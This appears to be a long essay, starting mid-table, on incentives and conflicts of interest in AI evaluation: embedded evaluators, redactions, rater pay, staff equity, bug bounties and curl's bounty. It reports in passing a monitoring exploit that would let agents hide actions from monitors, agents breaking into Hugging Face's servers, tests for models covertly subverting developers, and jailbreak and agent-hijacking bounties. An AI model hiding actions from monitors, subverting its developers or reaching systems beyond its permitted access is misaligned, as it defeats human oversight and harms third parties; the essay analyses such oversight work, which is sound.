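| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model tests, red-teaming and safeguards | Anthropic pays, and many details are still open |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
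| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Approved staff only, and OpenAI can redact evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

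OpenAI's earlier *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The November agreements give evaluators far more material, such as source code and training data, but each begins with an agreed scope. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

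Apollo Research structures its work differently, and in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it proposes verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

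This design discourages evaluators fairly well from neglecting flaws within its scope. A single counterexample refutes the claim that models have never attempted subversion, so an evaluator who finds one has clearly succeeded. But a severe flaw that bears on none of the four claims, such as help with biological weapons, falls outside the assessment. The design also depends on the claims being broad, because evaluators have reason to search much more widely when testing "models have not attempted subversion" than when testing "models passed our subversion test".

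OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in the same article that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

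Von Arx's objection seems strong for severe findings. An employee who has already seen a problem can save an evaluator weeks of searching, or point to one that no outsider would have thought of. Under these terms, an unlisted employee can't raise the problem with the evaluator without the employer knowing. Thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, which may make others more cautious whatever the merits of those cases. A flaw can therefore stay hidden even if Apollo isn't lenient.

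Thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's practices, so this is one of the clearest differences between the two programmes.

### Who decides what the public reads

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In a later pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

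OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

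Companies have a legitimate reason to want some control over what outside reviewers publish, because a description of how a model was trained may help a rival and details of a weakness may help an attacker. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control, and that Anthropic had become more open as talks went on.

Under its terms with METR, Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are partly similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

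Apollo faces a stricter rule about conversations with OpenAI employees. It can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

Letting evaluators disclose that a report was redacted is very useful to readers, even if the redacted material stays secret. Suppose that 20 of 100 assessments produce a serious finding. The companies remove it from 10 of those reports, and they remove harmless trade secrets from 24 of the other 80. If readers can't tell which reports were redacted, 90 reports appear to have no serious finding, but 10 of those (11%) had one removed. If evaluators mark the redactions, readers can divide those 90 into 34 marked reports, 10 of which (29%) had a serious finding removed, and 56 unmarked reports, which omit nothing serious the evaluator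 found. A company with nothing serious to hide then has a reason to redact less, so that readers don't suspect it.

Marking redactions doesn't help with flaws that the evaluator missed. The 56 unmarked reports are honest, but some may be based on a very shallow search.

### Renewed access

An evaluator can replace one donor with another, but it can get access to an unreleased Claude model only from Anthropic. This gives the company influence even over an evaluator that refuses its money, as METR has acknowledged.

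Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the rush happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power". If he is right, evaluators' dependence on the companies may mainly limit how much they search, rather than make them lenient about what they find. An evaluator who accepts five days, or one training run, has given up most of the search before it starts.

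Evaluators have a stronger incentive to please the developer when a short first contract is to be followed by a better one. Transluce's initial assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027. The follow-on would give Transluce more valuable access, including more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI could remove the incentive to please by committing to the follow-on before it sees Transluce's first conclusions.

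In one encouraging case, METR and Redwood published their criticisms of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and less than four weeks later OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR. Finding serious weaknesses evidently didn't end METR's access. But OpenAI had controlled the public summary of those weaknesses, so the case doesn't show how it would treat an evaluator who published something embarrassing against its wishes.

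### Future jobs

An evaluator's employees can also have interests that the organization doesn't. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may hold shares in an AI company from an earlier job, or later join a company they assessed. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

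An evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company may still have reason to search hard for flaws, because the company's safety team may want to hire the person who found one that everyone else missed. The company would probably be less keen on someone who described that flaw harshly to journalists. Job prospects may therefore soften how evaluators write about severe flaws more than they discourage the search for them, although no study has measured either effect in AI evaluation.

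Banning personal and professional ties between evaluators and AI companies outright would make qualified evaluators harder to find. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR says it already struggles to hire enough researchers. It has disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Taking one person off one assessment would lose much less expertise than excluding everyone who has worked at a leading company.

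### Donors' wishes

Refusing company money makes an evaluator more dependent on philanthropy. In September, the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the foundations that support METR. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, said the organisation hadn't received the shares.

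Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. But a financial stake would bias METR's reports only if its staff knew what the donors wanted and were willing to provide it. Bass traces the money but doesn't identify a finding that METR changed.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, belong to a network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies and their investors had the same relationship with environmental inspectors. Part of his point is that even scrupulously honest evaluators can fail to win trust.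 He uses METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

Donors can also lead evaluators to neglect some risks, even if the donors own no AI shares. Many fund evaluation because they fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. An evaluator who relies on them has good reason to study deception and autonomy, and less reason to study discrimination or harm to mental health. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks or the harms that most affect people. Donors with a wider range of concerns would help, but stricter rules on shareholdings wouldn't.

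### Publicity

Publicity helps evaluators recruit staff, raise money and gain political influence. It often counteracts leniency, because journalists seldom report that a model behaved well. It can also lead evaluators to focus on findings that are easy to report.

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which it found had doubled about every seven months over six years. Forecasters have found the measure useful, and METR does plenty of other work. But a result like this is also unusually useful to an evaluator seeking publicity. It alarms people who worry about AI, yet the developer has little reason to resent it because it is also evidence to investors and customers that the product is powerful. A finding that a company's incident log omits a third of incidents would attract less attention and offend the company more, even if it mattered more for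 safety.

An evaluator rewarded mainly by publicity would therefore run too many dramatic capability tests and too few dull checks on safeguards. Its reports might look tough, so readers worried only about leniency would miss the problem. A donor could try to correct this by paying specifically for work unlikely to make the news.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, the Forum published an open letter setting out how companies should treat embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it at first. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories ask for:

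- evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no reward contingent on findings
- several evaluation organisations, with different expertise, that can say where they disagree
- openness about methods, access and findings, with time-limited redactions and direct contact with company boards
- protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report
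- access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees

Accenture's other work with Anthropic appears to conflict with the first condition, and Apollo's list of approved OpenAI staff falls short of the last. The signatories include leaders of evaluation organisations, which would gain work if every company had to embed several such organisations. This interest doesn't weaken the individual arguments.

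The ban on rewards contingent on findings is clearly meant to stop developers from paying for favourable results. Read strictly, it also forbids a bonus for finding a confirmed severe flaw, and perhaps even for finding a planted one. Evaluators would then receive something like a flat fee, with no reward for searching hard. The Forum could allow bonuses for finding planted flaws if an outside body planted them and paid the bonuses, because the developer would then have no way to buy a favourable result.

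### AEF-1 and its critic

The Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard contains a checklist on the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed its four days with OpenAI's Astra in response to this checklist. Here the standard helped readers see how limited the search had been, but it didn't give SecureBio more time.

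Some people involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. In his second post, he argues that the standard has serious loopholes. Its checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. A person who left the developer last month, recently advised it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually require disclosures covering a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

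Bak-Coleman's example of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic fits this loophole, because the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. However, he knew of the talks because METR had disclosed them, even though this question didn't require it to. His criticism of the standard still holds, because a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered the question truthfully without disclosing the talks.

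The standard also says that the tested company must not control the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, and that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control. A competitor's stake would give Goodfire a reason to be harsh rather than lenient, since Anthropic might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. Goodfire also has links to OpenAI. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

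Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too relaxed about family, friends and colleagues, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with the influence of future access. The standard's drafters could fix the first two problems by asking more questions. The third is harder to fix, because an evaluator that discloses its hope of being invited back can still feel pressure while the company controls access to the model.

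All these objections concern leniency or excessive harshness. Closing every loophole would make reports easier to trust, but evaluators limited to four days and a narrow scope would still have those limits.

### Which rule helps with which bias

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by depth on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Grades could let customers and regulators tell a thorough audit from a quick one, which they usually can't do from a report that found no problems.

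| Rule | Effect on leniency | Effect on neglect |
|---|---|---|
| No reward contingent on findings | Stops developers paying for good news | None, and it may rule out bonuses for severe findings |
| No other business with the developer | Makes a bad report less costly to the evaluator | None |
| Disclosure of recent jobs and job talks | Lets readers discount a report | None |
| Narrow redactions that evaluators can challenge | Makes concealment visible | Little |
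| Funding that survives a bad report | Reduces fear of losing income | Allows longer projects |
| Employee-level access | May increase it, since the evaluator has more to lose | Makes a much wider search possible |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Makes a softened report easier to spot | Covers more kinds of flaw |
| Minimum time for testing | None | Leaves room for difficult searches |
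| Published grades of depth | None | Rewards thoroughness, if somebody demands high grades |

Employee-level access needs the most care because it helps with one bias but may worsen the other. An evaluator with a desk, a company laptop and daily contact with friendly colleagues has far more to lose than one who only has remote access to a model. Companies that grant employee-level access should therefore guarantee it for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes.

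When NPR examined the question at the end of September, none of these rules was legally binding. No law required outside evaluation of frontier models, and the EU's AI Act only recommended it for large developers. Kokotajlo argues that the balance of power will change only when the law requires evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

A legal requirement for audits could make auditors less thorough if it let developers choose any auditor. Suppose 5% of models have a severe flaw. A thorough auditor takes twenty days and finds 60% of these flaws, while a quick one takes five days and finds 20%. The thorough auditor gives a clean report 97% of the time and the quick one 99%. Clients would need to compare hundreds of audits to notice that difference, but they would notice the price and the delay immediately. Developers who wanted to meet the requirement cheaply would hire the quick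 auditor, and thorough ones would have to speed up or lose business. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum time or depth, and by giving every auditor some models with planted flaws to see which auditors actually search.

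## Current practice: how raters, company staff and bug hunters are paid

METR and Apollo Research can negotiate with AI companies over what they examine and publish. Most other people who check AI systems have to accept the terms they are offered. Contract raters are paid by the hour or by the task, a company's safety staff earn salaries and shares, and bug hunters are paid only when a company accepts their reports.

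### Raters on a timer

Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor whose raters check answers from Google's AI products. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted her article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for specialists. One rater at first had 30 minutes per task. Six months later, she had 15 minutes per task to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another rater initially heard that quality mattered more than quantity, but a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done".

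After a rater submits a score, other raters score the same answer, and if they disagree, they hold a "consensus meeting". A rater who has found an error the others missed could use the meeting to show them the source that proves the answer wrong. But one worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli, whom the article quotes, thinks such meetings can improve accuracy but that the more motivated rater, or the one with more cultural capital, may sway the result.

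Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many measures and don't directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Raters at other contractors describe similar pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. Of the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Only 14% of respondents found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. The respondents volunteered, many through worker networks, so these shares may not hold for raters in general.

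Some workers also lose pay if they exceed a task's time limit. A worker at the contractor Telus said he had five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. If he took ten minutes, he said, he would be paid for five. In 2026, a contractor for a leading AI lab said in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for overruns, while the project's workforce tripled.

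The harshest pay terms in the survey report were for red-teaming. A former worker at the platform Outlier had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. Suppose such a task pays $40 and any misbehaviour counts. A rater with a 90% chance of getting a rude reply and a 5% chance of getting instructions for a poison expects $36 from trying for the rude reply and $2 from trying for the instructions. She also earns less as the model gets safer, and nothing for a thorough search that finds no misbehaviour.

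### What an accuracy target rewards

One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training. How well such a target protects users depends on who decides what counts as accurate.

Suppose 4% of answers contain a serious error that takes half an hour to find. A task pays $4 for its allotted 15 minutes, and nearly all raters stop when the time runs out.

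| Rater | Pay per hour | Agreement with other raters | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 15 minutes and misses every serious error | $16 | 100% | 96% |
| Takes 30 minutes and finds every serious error | $8 | 96% | 100% |

If the contractor compares raters with each other, the careful rater misses the 97% target and the quick one meets it. Comparing them with an expert reverses the result, but only when serious errors are fairly common. If they occurred in 1% of answers, the quick rater would score 99% against the expert and still earn twice as much per hour. A rater can therefore meet a 97% target while missing every serious error, as long as fewer than 3% of answers contain one. The contractor could prevent this by reporting a separate score for answers that an expert knows to be seriously wrong.

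Contractors already have a way to test whether raters catch rare, serious errors. A Telus worker said that the company rates its workers weekly on quality-control tasks, and such errors could be planted in those tasks. He also said that the training covered only very ordinary tasks. If the quality-control tasks are just as ordinary, a good score on them doesn't show that a rater can catch a dangerous answer.

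A correct minority answer can also be marked down when the other rater knows less. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a non-expert marked down his work. He could appeal, but managers often advised workers to raise their average by completing more tasks instead. Raters at Google's contractors could skip prompts outside their expertise until December 2024, when Google told them to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. The note is a reasonable safeguard if someone with the right expertise reads it, but if the contractor records only the score, a rater's guess about chemotherapy looks the same as an oncologist's judgement.

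Raters who fear for their jobs have another reason not to disagree. The survey report gives two figures for the share of respondents who had been suspended by an employer, "nearly a quarter" and 31%, and says that 88% of those suspended went unpaid during the suspension. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, more than 200 GlobalLogic workers on Google's AI project lost their jobs. Workers allege that the company retaliated against organisers, and two have complained to the US National Labor Relations Board.

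These accounts document pressure on raters, but neither Bansal nor the survey compared the accuracy of ratings made under longer and shorter time limits. Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners rejected fewer applications when they had fewer hours to review them, which suggests what the effect might be, but patent examiners have far more training and job security than most raters.

Paying for every hour worked removes the reason to rush, but it can reward looking busy. Mercor, which hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and pays some specialists up to $250 an hour, makes them install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. The software can deter this, but it doesn't show whether someone who works the full hour is thinking hard. When a contractor pastes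 in a model's critique, the client gets a review that misses whatever the model missed, but believes a human has checked the answer.

### Safety staff who own shares

A company's own safety staff earn a salary whether or not they find problems, so they don't have to rush through tasks to make a living. But many also hold equity in the company whose product they test.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing shows how much money can be at stake. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June, after subtracting what holders must pay to use them. About $50.1 billion of this had vested, so holders could already use those options. The remaining $48.1 billion averages about $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 workers. That average includes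 executives and recent hires, and the filing doesn't show how the options are distributed, so a typical safety researcher may have much less.

Safety staff who own shares in their company have a financial reason to look for flaws that could ruin it, but they also lose money if reporting a flaw delays a launch. Suppose a researcher holds $5 million in shares and finds a flaw whose disclosure would delay a model and reduce the company's value by 1%. Reporting it would cost her $50,000. If the flaw has a 1% chance of causing an accident that halves the company's value, staying silent would cost her $25,000 on average. If the chance is 5%, silence would cost her $125,000 on average, so she would be better off financially if she reported it. These figures exclude harm to people outside the company, which could be far greater than the loss to shareholders.

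The option to sell shares early weakens the incentive further. Under the terms in Anthropic's filing, some holders can transfer up to 10% of their covered shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. A researcher who sells early can avoid the loss from a flaw discovered two years later. A longer holding period would give safety staff more reason to care about such flaws, but it would also tie more of their wealth to the company while they test its models.

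The people who decide what to do about a severe finding have similar interests. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, some of the shares awarded to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vest over time and only once the registration for the listing takes effect. At the end of 2025 he held unvested awards worth around $30.3 million. Such awards are common at companies preparing to list, and they aren't evidence that anyone at Anthropic has ignored a flaw.

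Internal findings can also stop a launch despite the money at stake. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. This is encouraging, but an unreliable model would probably also have disappointed customers, so a flaw that harms only people who aren't customers would be a harder test.

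### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff also have to consider the possible consequences of discussing a flaw with outsiders. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

Korbak said he was told that OpenAI fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak added that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In an open letter, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for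 putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI denies this. It said that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). But as Khushi points out in *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, the company didn't reveal the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

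Other staff don't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong either, so the simplest way for them to protect themselves is to tell evaluators less. The researchers warned of a similar effect on open discussion inside the company.

OpenAI said it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Staff would find that promise more reassuring if they had a written list of what they may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first. The list could also protect trade secrets, because staff would know which subjects to avoid.

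### What OpenAI's bounties leave out

Bug hunters don't depend on one employer, so they can report an embarrassing flaw without risking a salary. But they decide what to look for based on the bounty's terms. OpenAI published terms for three programmes in 2026.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Highest advertised reward | What earns little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Bug Bounty (March) | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, weak account controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrated harm |
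| GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty (April) | One prompt that gets answers to all five biosafety questions | $25,000, for the first success | Partial successes, unless OpenAI chooses to reward them |
| Bio Bounty Program (July) | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Partial successes, unless OpenAI chooses to reward them |

OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty to cover misuse and safety problems that aren't ordinary security flaws. According to Briefly's news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for dealing with them.

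OpenAI requires that a reported attack using hidden text to hijack an agent work at least half the time. This rule saves OpenAI from investigating attacks that worked by chance, but it also excludes attacks that a criminal could use by trying repeatedly. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. OpenAI could instead accept any success rate that a hunter can demonstrate reliably. For example, 100 successes in 1,000 automated attempts would show a real weakness.

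OpenAI may reward reports of flaws outside the listed categories if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is reasonable for a team that needs to fix things, but it may leave some important discoveries unrewarded. If a hunter discovers that a model deceives users in certain long conversations, neither the hunter nor OpenAI may know how to stop it. The training of critic models only on successful revisions similarly left out flaws that were found but not fixed.

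The biosafety programmes pay for severe findings of a kind that the general programme excludes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its full $25,000 prize only for the first universal jailbreak. If 50 equally skilled hunters entered and there was a 40% chance that one of them would succeed, each could expect to earn 0.4 × $25,000 / 50 = $200 on average. That is poor pay for a week of specialist work, so the programme would mainly attract people who wanted recognition or cared about the risk. A second jailbreak could reveal a different weakness, but its finder was not guaranteed a reward.

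In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the prize, which makes a long search more worthwhile. Hunters must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Screening applicants reduces the number of poor reports reviewers must read and limits who gets to practise extracting dangerous biological information, but it also keeps out hunters with unusual ideas and no credentials. The non-disclosure agreement may prevent the public from learning how often the safeguards fail.

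### The flood of reports at curl

Software bounties have existed for much longer, and the one for curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, shows what can happen when AI makes reports very easy to write. Between 2019 and January 2026, the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. For most of that time, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in plausible-looking reports that AI had largely made up.

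According to LWN's report on a talk by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, he first tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. He also complained that "every report is labeled critical", although by mid-2026 the project hadn't published a vulnerability it rated as high severity since October 2023. A hunter who hopes for a large reward loses little by exaggerating, so the label stops helping reviewers decide what to read first.

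Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 and returned to its old reporting platform in March without offering money. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. These figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per month as in 2025. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use.

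Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement in reports after curl stopped paying for them. When Stenberg informally asked other open-source maintainers, people from more than 25 other projects said they had seen the same trend, which curl's decision can hardly have caused. Payment alone is also unlikely to have caused the earlier bad reports, because other open-source projects that paid bounties avoided curl's surge in reports during 2025. Curl's experience shows that many people will look for flaws without payment, at least in well-known software where a discovery may help their reputation.

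A refundable deposit might discourage junk reports without ending rewards. Suppose a fabricated report takes no money to produce and has a 2% chance of earning $1,000 by luck, so it is worth $20 on average. If the project requires a $25 deposit and returns it only for valid reports, the sender loses $4.50 on average. A researcher who is 30% sure of a real flaw still expects to gain $282.50. Curl's team considered charging for reports but decided against it because international payments would be a burden and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Even a small deposit may be a serious obstacle for those people.

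The curl project's volunteers and few paid developers now receive more good reports than they can comfortably handle, a newer problem that a deposit wouldn't solve. Stenberg expects the overload to get worse and warns that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools before projects fix them. Google has also temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty and is restructuring its rewards to focus on complex memory-safety flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

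AI companies may have even more trouble checking reports. A developer can often confirm a software bug by running the code, but a biologist may need hours to decide whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon. If a company raises its reward for severe findings without hiring more people to check them, the most important report could wait behind hundreds of others that their submitters also call critical.
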